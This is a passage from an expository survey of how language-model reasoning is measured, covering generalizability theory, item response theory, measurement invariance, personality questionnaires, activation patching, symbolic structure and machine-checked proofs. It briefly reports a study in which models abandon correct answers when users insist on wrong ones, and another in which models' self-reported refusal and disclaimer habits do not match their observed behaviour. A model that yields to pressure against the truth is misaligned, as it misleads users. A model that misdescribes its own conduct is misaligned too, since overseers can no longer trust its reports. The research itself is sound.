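*X<sub>miw</sub>* = *μ* + *ν<sub>m</sub>* + *ν<sub>i</sub>* + *ν<sub>w</sub>* + *ν<sub>mi</sub>* + *ν<sub>mw</sub>* + *ν<sub>iw</sub>* + *ν<sub>miw,e</sub>*,

where *μ* is the overall average and each *ν* is a deviation with its own variance.

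| Part | Source of the variance |
|---|---|
| Model (*m*) | Some models are better overall |
| Question (*i*) | Some questions are harder for every model |
| Wording (*w*) | Some wordings raise or lower every model's score |
| Model by question (*mi*) | Models are good at different questions |
| Model by wording (*mw*) | A wording suits some models better than others |
| Question by wording (*iw*) | A wording makes particular questions harder for every model |
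| Remainder (*miw,e*) | Combinations of all three, and chance |

The wording part and the model-by-wording part have different consequences, as these invented scores show.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 71% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Wording 2 lowers every model's score by 10 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. Wording 3 has the same average, but B now beats A because the wording affects the two models differently. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' answers about imaginary alien creatures, therefore reports both how much the scores shift between wordings and how well the rankings agree. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with a paraphrase, but its rank would not change if the other models' scores rose by about as much.

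The *generalizability coefficient* measures how reliably a test ranks the models. The following formulas are adapted from Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' English. For a test with *n<sub>i</sub>* questions and *n<sub>w</sub>* wordings, the variance that disturbs the ranking is

*σ*²(*δ*) = *σ*²<sub>*mi*</sub>/*n<sub>i</sub>* + *σ*²<sub>*mw*</sub>/*n<sub>w</sub>* + *σ*²<sub>*miw,e*</sub>/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>w</sub>*),

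and the coefficient is *σ*²<sub>*m*</sub>/(*σ*²<sub>*m*</sub> + *σ*²(*δ*)). Adding questions shrinks the first and last terms, but only adding wordings shrinks the middle one.

Suppose a test is so long that the first and last terms are negligible, the variance between models is 40 squared percentage points, and the model-by-wording variance is 10. With one wording, the coefficient is 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. Averaging each model's score over ten wordings raises it to 40/(40 + 1), or about 0.98. If effects are normally distributed and two models' true averages are 5 points apart, the chance that the weaker one scores higher falls from about 13 percent to well under 0.1 percent.

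This coefficient leaves out the wording part, which doesn't affect rankings. A researcher who cares about the scores themselves needs the *dependability coefficient*, which also counts the wording part as error. If the wording part has a variance of 25 in the example, dependability is 40/(40 + 10 + 25) = 0.53 with one wording and 40/(40 + 1 + 2.5) = 0.92 with ten.

A high generalizability coefficient therefore doesn't mean that wording has no effect on the models' scores. If an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score by 30 points, their ranking would stay exactly the same.

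### Estimates from real tests

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this approach to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The analysis used 200 questions, three models and four wordings to divide the uncertainty in the average score by source. The choice of questions accounted for about 80 percent of the uncertainty, and all sources involving the wording together accounted for 2.7 percent. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across the wordings.

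A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking these responses wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7 to 70 percent, so Messing excluded this wording. The estimate thus depends heavily on which wordings researchers accept as equivalent, and the theory doesn't determine which ones are. Kishore points out that a paraphrase with an added grading criterion is a different test.

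Messing also cites a much higher estimate from Romanou and colleagues, whose changes explained nearly half of the variance in performance. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because those changes included typing errors, which Messing's wordings did not, and because the estimates are shares of different totals.

Rewording a prompt can affect models differently even when it barely changes the average result. Messing analysed a safety test in which three language models judged whether other models' responses were acceptable. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4 percent, because rewording made some judges stricter relative to others.

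Even small interactions can reorder models that are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models on three versions of its prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14 percent of the gap between the best and worst models (0.242). Yet some models moved by as many as seven places. Kendall's rank correlation between prompts averaged 0.683, so about 16 percent of the pairs of models swapped order. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, and the large moves came from the middle, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in score moves a model several places.

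Adding prompts to an average helps most when there are few to begin with. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a test of reasoning about tables, rankings based on a single prompt format agreed poorly. Agreement rose with the number of formats averaged, with the largest gain between about two and eight. Similarly, the coefficient for the invented test above is 0.89 with two wordings, 0.97 with eight and hardly higher with ten.

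Repeating the same prompt helps much less than varying it, because repeated runs average out chance but share any effect of the wording. In Kishore's simulated data, the grades from repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. The generalizability coefficient for a single grade was 0.74 when differences between models and prompts counted as error. Running the same prompt five times raised it to 0.78, while using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

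### Purpose and phrasing

The same method can compare how a model responds to changes that should affect its answer with how it responds to changes that shouldn't. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, split the variance in a model's answers into three parts. If *v* is the number a model gives as its answer, *I* the user's purpose and *p* the prompt that expresses it, then

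Var(*v*) = Var(E[*v*|*I*]) + E[Var(E[*v*|*p*] | *I*)] + E[Var(*v*|*p*)].

The first part comes from the purpose, the second from the phrasing and the third from differences between answers to the very same prompt.

Suppose users ask how many trucks they need to move either 10 or 40 boxes, and each of these two purposes is phrased in two ways. A model's average answers for the two phrasings are 1 and 3 trucks for 10 boxes, and 5 and 7 trucks for 40. The averages for the two purposes are 2 and 6, so purpose contributes a variance of 4. Each phrasing's average differs from the average for its purpose by 1, so phrasing contributes a variance of 1. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 3, the total variance is 8. Purpose accounts for 50 percent of it, phrasing for 12.5 percent and chance for 37.5 percent.

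Kunievsky and Evans wrote 15 tasks about health, logistics, travel, finance and social planning. Each task had three purposes, such as three numbers of boxes. GPT-4o-mini rephrased the prompts by translating them through two other languages and back into English, then discarded any whose request had changed. Kunievsky and Evans kept 50 varied phrasings per task and collected 50 answers to each phrasing for every purpose, or 7,500 answers per task from each model. They tested five open models from Meta and Google, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

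Differences between answers to the same prompt made up the largest part of the variation for every model, which is reasonable for questions that leave so much to the reader's assumptions. The purpose generally mattered most for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and least for the two smallest models, but the phrasing also mattered slightly more for the larger models. Kunievsky and Evans divided the purpose part by the sum of the purpose and phrasing parts. This ratio was highest for the largest model in four of the five subject areas, often by a small margin.

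The truck task shows why both parts are necessary. For Llama 3.1 8B, phrasing accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variance, so the model would look very stable in a test of rewording alone. But its answer also hardly changed when the number of boxes did. The 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to phrasing, but it clearly recommended more trucks for more boxes.

These percentages depend on the purposes the researchers choose. In the invented example, if a larger load replaced the 40 boxes and raised the average answer from 6 to 10 trucks, the purpose part would increase from 4 to 16. Its share would rise from 50 to 80 percent, even though the model's sensitivity to phrasing hadn't changed. Researchers can therefore use the shares to compare models on the same task, but a given share can mean different things on different tasks. The shares also don't measure correctness, so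 a model that always recommended one truck per box would score very well.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in testing whether models give up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. It used five kinds of pressure, such as claiming authority, and worded each in several ways. On a log-odds scale, the spread between the kinds was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. Someone who had used only one wording of each kind could still have ranked some of the milder kinds wrongly.

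### Item response theory

Generalizability theory deals with average scores over many questions. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question, so it can find the particular questions that a rewording has affected. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the probability that test taker *m* correctly answers question *i* is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ<sub>m</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*))).

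Here *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the test taker's ability and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the question's difficulty, both measured in logits. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50 percent.

More complex versions add a discrimination parameter *a<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how sharply a question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and a guessing parameter *c<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that a very weak test taker is right anyway:

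*P* = *c<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *c<sub>i</sub>*)/(1 + exp(−*a<sub>i</sub>*(*θ<sub>m</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*))).

A question shows *differential item functioning* when test takers of equal ability find it harder in one group than in another, or on one version of the test than on another. In the Rasch model, this is a shift in the question's difficulty, *b<sub>i</sub>*. If rewording a question raises its difficulty by one logit, a language model that had a 50 percent chance of solving it now has a chance of 1/(1 + *e*), or 27 percent.

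The same shift costs a stronger model fewer points.

| Ability above the original difficulty | Original | Reworded, one logit harder | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 2 logits | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 4 logits | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

A small drop in a strong model's percentage score may therefore reflect the same change in difficulty as a large drop in a weaker model's score. This makes it harder to claim that better models have become less sensitive to wording.

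To apply the method to prompts, researchers would give many models both versions of a test and estimate each question's difficulty in each version. The mixed-effects reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic estimated one average shift for all the templates, whereas this analysis estimates a separate shift for each question. These separate shifts could help explain a drop in scores. If faulty paraphrases caused the drop, a few questions should have large shifts and the rest almost none. If many models had memorized the original of a famous problem, that problem should become unusually hard when its numbers change.

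### Translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such shifts in two translated tests, MGSM and a multilingual version of MMLU. MGSM is a set of 250 grade-school word problems in 11 languages, and the MMLU version has 400 questions in each of seven languages. They gave each test to about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

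Models may be less able in Swahili than in English, which would lower their scores on every question. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues chose *anchor items*, questions whose difficulty they assumed had not changed in translation. They picked the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. If the anchors looked half a logit harder in Swahili, they would attribute that to lower ability and subtract half a logit from every other question's shift in difficulty.

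| Test | Tested questions with a significant shift from English | Range across languages | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

For a model with a 50 percent chance of solving a question in English, the average shift would change that chance by roughly 22 percentage points, and by 38 points on questions with significant shifts. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The percentages exclude the anchors, so they correspond to about 36 percent of all MGSM questions and 24 percent of all MMLU questions.

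These rates show that a translated arithmetic problem can be much harder or easier than the original for the same models, even after correcting for their general ability in the language. They don't show why. The translation may have been clumsy or ambiguous, or the models may have seen the English original in training. Translation also changes a question much more than an English paraphrase does, so the rates don't indicate how many questions a typical rewording would affect.

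Despite these shifts, subsets of questions that Dhar and colleagues chose in one language usually ranked models well in another. For MGSM, the rank correlation with the full test was about 0.95. The total score can stay stable because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out over many questions.

### Measurement invariance

*Measurement invariance* is a more general requirement. In William Meredith's 1993 definition, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply to language models, a score *X* is invariant if

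*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

for every ability level *y* and group *g*. *F* is the distribution of scores, and *ξ* is the *construct*, the ability or trait that the test is meant to measure. In other words, once we know a test taker's ability, learning the group tells us nothing more about the likely score. To apply this to prompts, let *g* be the wording that a model received.

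Researchers usually test a more limited form of invariance with a factor model, which describes the score on question *i* as

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*.

The intercept *α<sub>i</sub>* is the expected score when *ξ* is zero, the loading *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the score rises with the construct, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random error. Invariance has three main levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

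| Level | What must be the same in both versions | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which construct | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other measures |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |

Invented scores for a group of problems show what the last two levels add. Ability is in standard deviations from the average model.

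| Ability | Original (60 + 10*ξ*) | Lower intercept (52 + 10*ξ*) | Lower loading (60 + 4*ξ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 42 | 56 |
| 0 | 60 | 52 | 60 |
| +1 | 70 | 62 | 64 |

The rewording in the third column satisfies metric but not scalar invariance. It lowers every model's score by 8 points, so a model tested only on this version would look less able than an equally good one tested on the original. The rewording in the last column fails metric invariance. Its average score is the same as the original's, so comparing averages would show no effect, but it separates strong models from weak ones much less well. Configural invariance would fail if, say, scores on the original arithmetic problems rose and fell together, but scores on the reworded ones split into two groups depending on whether the problem contained an irrelevant clause.

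Researchers fit a series of factor models, forcing more of the parameters to be equal each time, and check whether the fit gets much worse. One common rule is to accept the stricter model if three measures of fit each change by no more than 0.01. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study about saving water and energy, uses this rule. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested each level of invariance on questionnaire answers that a language model had generated for simulated men and women. The comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level and 0.932 at the scalar level. The last drop is about twice what the rule allows, so average scores for the simulated men and women may not be comparable.

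### Personality tests given to models

Much of the research on measurement invariance in language models uses personality questionnaires, which have no correct answers and don't test reasoning. This research shows how a score can look meaningful even when the test doesn't measure in a model what it measures in people. But a model that fails to give a human pattern of answers to a questionnaire may still be able to solve arithmetic problems.

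A questionnaire might contain both "I am outgoing" and "I tend to be quiet", with the scoring reversed for the second. A language model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are often close to this midpoint, so the language model would appear to have an ordinary human personality. A factor model would reveal the problem, because people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other.

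*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared the structure of people's and models' answers. No language model's data acceptably fitted any of the human personality models. Without a common structure whose loadings and intercepts they could compare, the researchers could not test metric or scalar invariance. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a similar study in which models' answers grouped by scoring direction rather than by trait.

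*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports better results than earlier work for configural invariance, the weakest level. Models answered personality questions as particular people would, based on information about those people. Configural invariance between the people and their digital twins held for many combinations of model and background information. For others, it held only after the researchers removed some questions, often the same one about openness. However, the study tested whether a model can reproduce the differences between people, not whether it has a personality of its own.

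Reliable answers don't guarantee a valid test either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about things models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each of 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five traits with very high internal consistency (at least 0.93 out of 1). But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings hardly correlated with the models' self-descriptions (0.09 on average).

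Contreras also found that the item format affected how the models ranked. Some items were statements to agree or disagree with, and others described a situation and offered four responses. Both kinds covered the same tendencies, and either alone would have produced a stable ranking, but the rankings from the two kinds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The answers were fairly consistent when the researchers rephrased the items or changed the punctuation, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Consistency under rewording didn't make the tests valid, because the scores did not match how the models behaved when they wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods or gave advice. On sexism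 and racism, models with higher test scores tended to show less of the corresponding behaviour.

### The limits of these methods

Psychometric methods usually rely on hundreds or thousands of independent test takers. Language models are often not independent, because they are versions of one another or were trained on much of the same text. In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) created 240 test takers by training a few model designs on different amounts and kinds of data. Contreras collected over 258,000 responses but treated the sample size as 25, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. Jung and colleagues skipped factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

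*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applies to model evaluation a standard formula from survey research for how much correlation between test takers increases the variance of an average. If test takers come in groups of *n* and those in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1) times what it would be if they were all independent. For 100 models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the sample gives about as much information as 18 independent models. Dhar and colleagues' significance tests don't appear to correct for this, so some of the shifts they found may be less certain than they look. Standard corrections for such correlations don't fully solve the problem when there are only 11 to 20 independent groups, because tests at the 5 percent level still give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the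 time.

The results also describe a population of test takers. They can show that a rewording makes a question harder for most models, but disputes about reasoning often concern a single model. That model may be an exception, especially if it is much stronger than those in the sample.

A shift that affects every question equally is a deeper problem. In the Rasch model, making every question harder by *c* logits has exactly the same effect as lowering every model's ability by *c*, because

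(*θ<sub>m</sub>* − *c*) − *b<sub>i</sub>* = *θ<sub>m</sub>* − (*b<sub>i</sub>* + *c*).

Data alone cannot separate a question's difficulty from a model's ability, so researchers must make an assumption. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a translated question is equally difficult in every language and attributes all differences to the models' ability in that language. Dhar and colleagues assume only that the difficulty of their anchors is unchanged on average. If all the anchors had become harder in translation, their method would mistake this for lower ability.

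This limit is closely related to the dispute about competence and performance. Suppose an irrelevant clause lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by one logit on every question. A defender of the models can say that the clause makes the problems harder to read, and a sceptic can say that the models' ability to reason depends on clean text. Both descriptions predict the same scores, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as whether the loss disappears when the prompt includes a warning that some details may be irrelevant.

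Finally, invariance shows that two versions of a test measure the same construct, but not that the construct is reasoning. If models had memorized the answers to both versions of every question, the versions could be perfectly invariant as measures of memory. Kishore built a similar problem into the simulated data by making the model graders reward longer responses. Their grades were still highly reliable, and they agreed with human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. Only a direct test for an effect of length revealed the problem. To find out whether a test measures reasoning, researchers have to compare its scores with another measure, such as performance on problems that a model can't have memorized.

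### Human tests and strict standards

Many researchers doubt that tests designed for people should be used to evaluate models at all. Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the number isn't a pulse. They argue that because developers calibrate a test on a particular human population, researchers can't interpret a model's score the same way without first showing that the test works for models too. They want tests developed specifically for AI. Lin is less restrictive but requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ranked answers, before anyone compares average scores between people and models. Lin thinks comparisons between models or between sets of prompts may require it too.

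In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose adapting psychometric methods to AI by treating models as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that the models have human psychology. On this view, a model's behaviour has stable patterns that affect whether people should trust it, and researchers can measure those patterns without settling what produces them. The proposal is compatible with much of what Sühr and colleagues want, since both would validate tests on models. But Contreras found that a test designed for models isn't necessarily valid.

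The objection to using human tests on models is stronger for personality than for arithmetic. An arithmetic problem has the same correct answer whether a child or a model solves it, but the conclusion people draw from a correct answer may not apply to both. A teacher who sees a child solve twenty similar problems expects the child to solve another, because in children these successes usually go together. A model might solve all twenty and fail a reworded version of one, so researchers have to check whether the same expectation is justified for models.

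Researchers also disagree about how strict the standard should be. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "trivial and irrelevant" to judge a model's ability to simulate personality by factor models and invariance tests, partly because data from different human populations often fail these tests too. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks the trait. But when human data fail, researchers usually conclude that the groups' average scores may not be comparable, and the same caution applies to models.

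One compromise, which Dhar and colleagues suggest for translated benchmarks, is to identify the questions that shift and rewrite or remove them. This works when the aim is a fair comparison between languages, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of prompt sensitivity. If researchers remove every question that an irrelevant clause makes harder, they are left with a test on which such clauses make no difference. Researchers studying how wording affects models should remove only the questions whose meaning has changed and report how much each remaining question shifts.

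## Evidence that does not rest on wording

A model can score the same on every wording of a test by relying on memory, so it helps to check conclusions about reasoning against other kinds of evidence. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity and see how its answers change, generate their own data and train small models on it, or pose problems that nobody has solved yet.

### Attention heads that respond to content or structure

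When Gemma 4 12B changes its answer because a mountain has replaced a painting, the answer alone doesn't reveal which parts of the network caused the change. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the causes in individual attention heads. They used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another:

1. The model reads a base prompt, in which a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around. The researchers record the logit difference, which is the raw score of the correct answer minus the raw score of the wrong one.
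2. The model reads an altered prompt, and the researchers save the output of one attention head.
3. The model reads the base prompt again, but the researchers overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
4. The researchers subtract the new logit difference from the original one. The result measures how much the answer depends on what that head contributed.

In this invented example, the logit difference on the base prompt is 3.0.

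| Head | After a patch from "south of Ali" | Effect of the relation | After a patch from "mountain" | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Head A is *abstraction-sensitive* because it affects the answer mainly when the relation changes, while Head B is *content-sensitive*. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged such effects over 2,730 pairs of prompts and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages. To save computing time, they estimated each effect from the head's direct contribution to the final scores. This estimate leaves out any effect the head has through later parts of the network.

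They then used *ablation*, which removes a head's contribution by setting its output to zero. They ablated the most content-sensitive heads, from a few up to half of all the heads in the model, measuring each time how well the model's answers still correlated with people's. They did the same with the most abstraction-sensitive heads and with randomly chosen heads.

Removing even a few content-sensitive attention heads made Gemma's answers less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than removing random heads did. In a regression, the correlation with people's answers was 0.20 lower after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing abstraction-sensitive ones. The gap was 0.14 across the 15 best models and 0.45 for Gemma on scenarios that differed only in a noun, such as coffee or stew.

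Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also weakened the preference for correct answers more than the other removals did. Sensitivity to content is a source of errors, but the same heads also help the models get everyday questions right.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching is what makes the models' answers human-like. This conclusion calls for caution because the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers. Damage there affects everything that later layers compute, including the input to the abstraction-sensitive heads, so some of the difference between the two kinds of head may come from their position rather than their function. The criterion for abstraction sensitivity is also loose, because changing "north" to "south" changes a word as well as a relation, and a head that merely reacts to the word "north" could meet it.

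Even so, because one network can contain both kinds of head, it is hard to argue that a model either reasons or matches patterns. Gemma has heads for relations despite its errors, but its human-like answers depend much more on the content-sensitive heads, so having heads for relations doesn't show that it reasons abstractly. How much it relies on each kind could also vary from one question to the next.

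This method requires access to a model's internals, so Studdiford and Lupyan could not apply it to GPT-5.2, which outscored people on the same scenarios.

### Symbolic structure inside networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested for a representation that systematically combines each word with its position in a structure. This is more demanding than testing for a reaction to a word, because a head could react to "north" and still be far from representing who is north of whom.

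A network has to represent "cats chase dogs" as a list of numbers. If it simply added up the vectors for the three words, "dogs chase cats" would get the same list. In 1987 Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed a solution called a *tensor product representation*. It pairs each element of a structure, the *filler*, with a position, the *role*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers, and the grids are then added together:

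*E* = *W*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *r<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*.

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors for a filler and its role, and *W* and *b* reshape the total into the final vector *E*.

For a small invented example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1), and ignore the verb.

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | First column of the summed grids | Second column |
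|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The plain sums are identical, but the grids differ depending on which animal does the chasing. The vector for "subject" is also the same whichever noun fills that role, which is role-filler independence in mathematical form.

Engineers don't build this formula into language models, so McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks had learned something equivalent. They fitted the formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. A version of the formula that recorded which words were present but not their order usually failed this test on tasks where order mattered.

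The tests covered seven open language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and used the vector that each model computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list. By that point the model has processed the whole text. A separate program, trained to reconstruct the text from this vector, did so perfectly for simple sentences, whether it was given the model's own vector or the formula's version.

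That result shows what information the vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model performed six tasks: short sums, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced its vectors for the whole problem in every layer, leaving only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. On every task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

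The researchers also edited single parts of the representation. GPT-OSS was given −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", and the model answered −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4. In another edit, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model rewrote the sentence as though the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90 percent of the time.

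These edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure, because the structure predicts a specific new answer for each edit. But a network could pass these tests by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, which would not be role-filler independence. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the formula, then checked whether it predicted the network's vectors for them. The formula did much better than chance on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exception was arithmetic, so the evidence for independent roles is weakest in the area where researchers have argued most about prompt sensitivity.

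The structure is also imprecise. On complicated sentences, the separate program reconstructed the text correctly 71 percent of the time from vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96 percent of the time from the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that networks approximate symbolic structure without fully implementing it. This result is compatible with the partial role-filler independence that Studdiford and Lupyan expect from a pattern-matching system, although McCoy and colleagues emphasize that the structure is present, while Studdiford and Lupyan emphasize that it is incomplete.

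Structured representations don't guarantee stable answers. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for combinations in its training data. The tests also covered a narrow range of problems, used roles that the researchers had chosen in advance, and examined how the model represents a problem, not how it works out the answer.

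### Models trained on known data

It is hard to establish which combinations are new to a commercial model, because companies rarely disclose their training data and test examples may have leaked into it. Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what data it was trained on.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu and colleagues trained small models on computer-generated word problems. Each problem described quantities that depended on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in several classrooms, and included some that were irrelevant to the question. There were far too many possible solution patterns to memorize, but the models solved new problems, including ones that needed more steps than any in their training, and usually left out unnecessary calculations.

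The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the models' internal activity. Before a model had written the first sentence of its solution, a probe could identify which quantities the model would need. The probes also helped explain errors, because when a model's internal activity wrongly represented a quantity as necessary, the model tended to calculate it. So these models planned part of the solution in advance, which a test based on final answers could not have shown.

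A year later, Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained small models on letter puzzles that combined two operations. One replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, so that COLD becomes PBYQ with a shift of thirteen. The other moves letters from the front of the word to the end, so that COLD becomes OLDC. The models were perfect on combinations they had been trained on but failed almost completely on new ones. They sometimes wrote plausible steps before a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new combinations largely fixed the problem. The researchers concluded that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data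 and breaks down outside them.

The two studies tested similar kinds of network, so the training data probably explains much of the difference between them. A general method was more useful than memorized solutions for the word problems because they varied enormously, but a model could master the letter puzzles by learning a few fixed combinations. McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect of training in their own small networks. Networks that had learned to reverse or copy a list represented the order of its letters. For networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a formula that left out the original order worked well.

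McCoy and colleagues' work also gives a rare direct comparison between small and large models. The formula fitted both small networks trained on lists of up to six letters and language models trained on ordinary text. However, each vector in the small standard Transformers needed to hold only one letter and its position, while the vectors in GPT-OSS combined information about many earlier tokens and used roles specific to the task. Small and large models can therefore share a general form of representation even when their particular solutions differ.

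Failure rates are less likely to carry over from a model that has seen a few combinations of two operations to one trained on a large part of the internet. Similarly, the word-problem study proves that a Transformer can learn to plan a solution, but not that any particular commercial model has.

### Proofs of open problems

A model's training data could not have contained the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presents an internal model's solutions to open problems, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so an argument that merely sounds convincing won't pass.

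Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. Of the released problems, 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. In one of the checked results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, but this statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

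The results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) cover many fields, and those in computer science alone range from multiplying matrices to scheduling jobs on three machines. Success across such different problems makes it less likely that the model had learned one narrow trick.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported three more results on 26 October. In one, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and Lean confirmed the proof. Researchers had generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. A system that repeated what it had read would therefore have answered that the hypothesis was probably true.

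A system that can only retrieve stored solutions has practically no chance of producing such a proof. A single checked proof is therefore enough to reject retrieval alone as the explanation for the model that produced it, whereas a drop in score after a rewording is usually compatible with both retrieval and reasoning. The proofs also meet Mirzadeh and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning, which requires reaching a novel goal by logical steps.

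The model could not plausibly have found its proofs by generating huge numbers of random attempts and keeping whatever passed the check. OpenAI says each result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, which is too little time to find a proof many pages long by blind guessing. The zeta result, whose proof runs to 199 pages, did not come from the standard procedure and may have taken much longer, but blind guessing would not find a proof of that length either.

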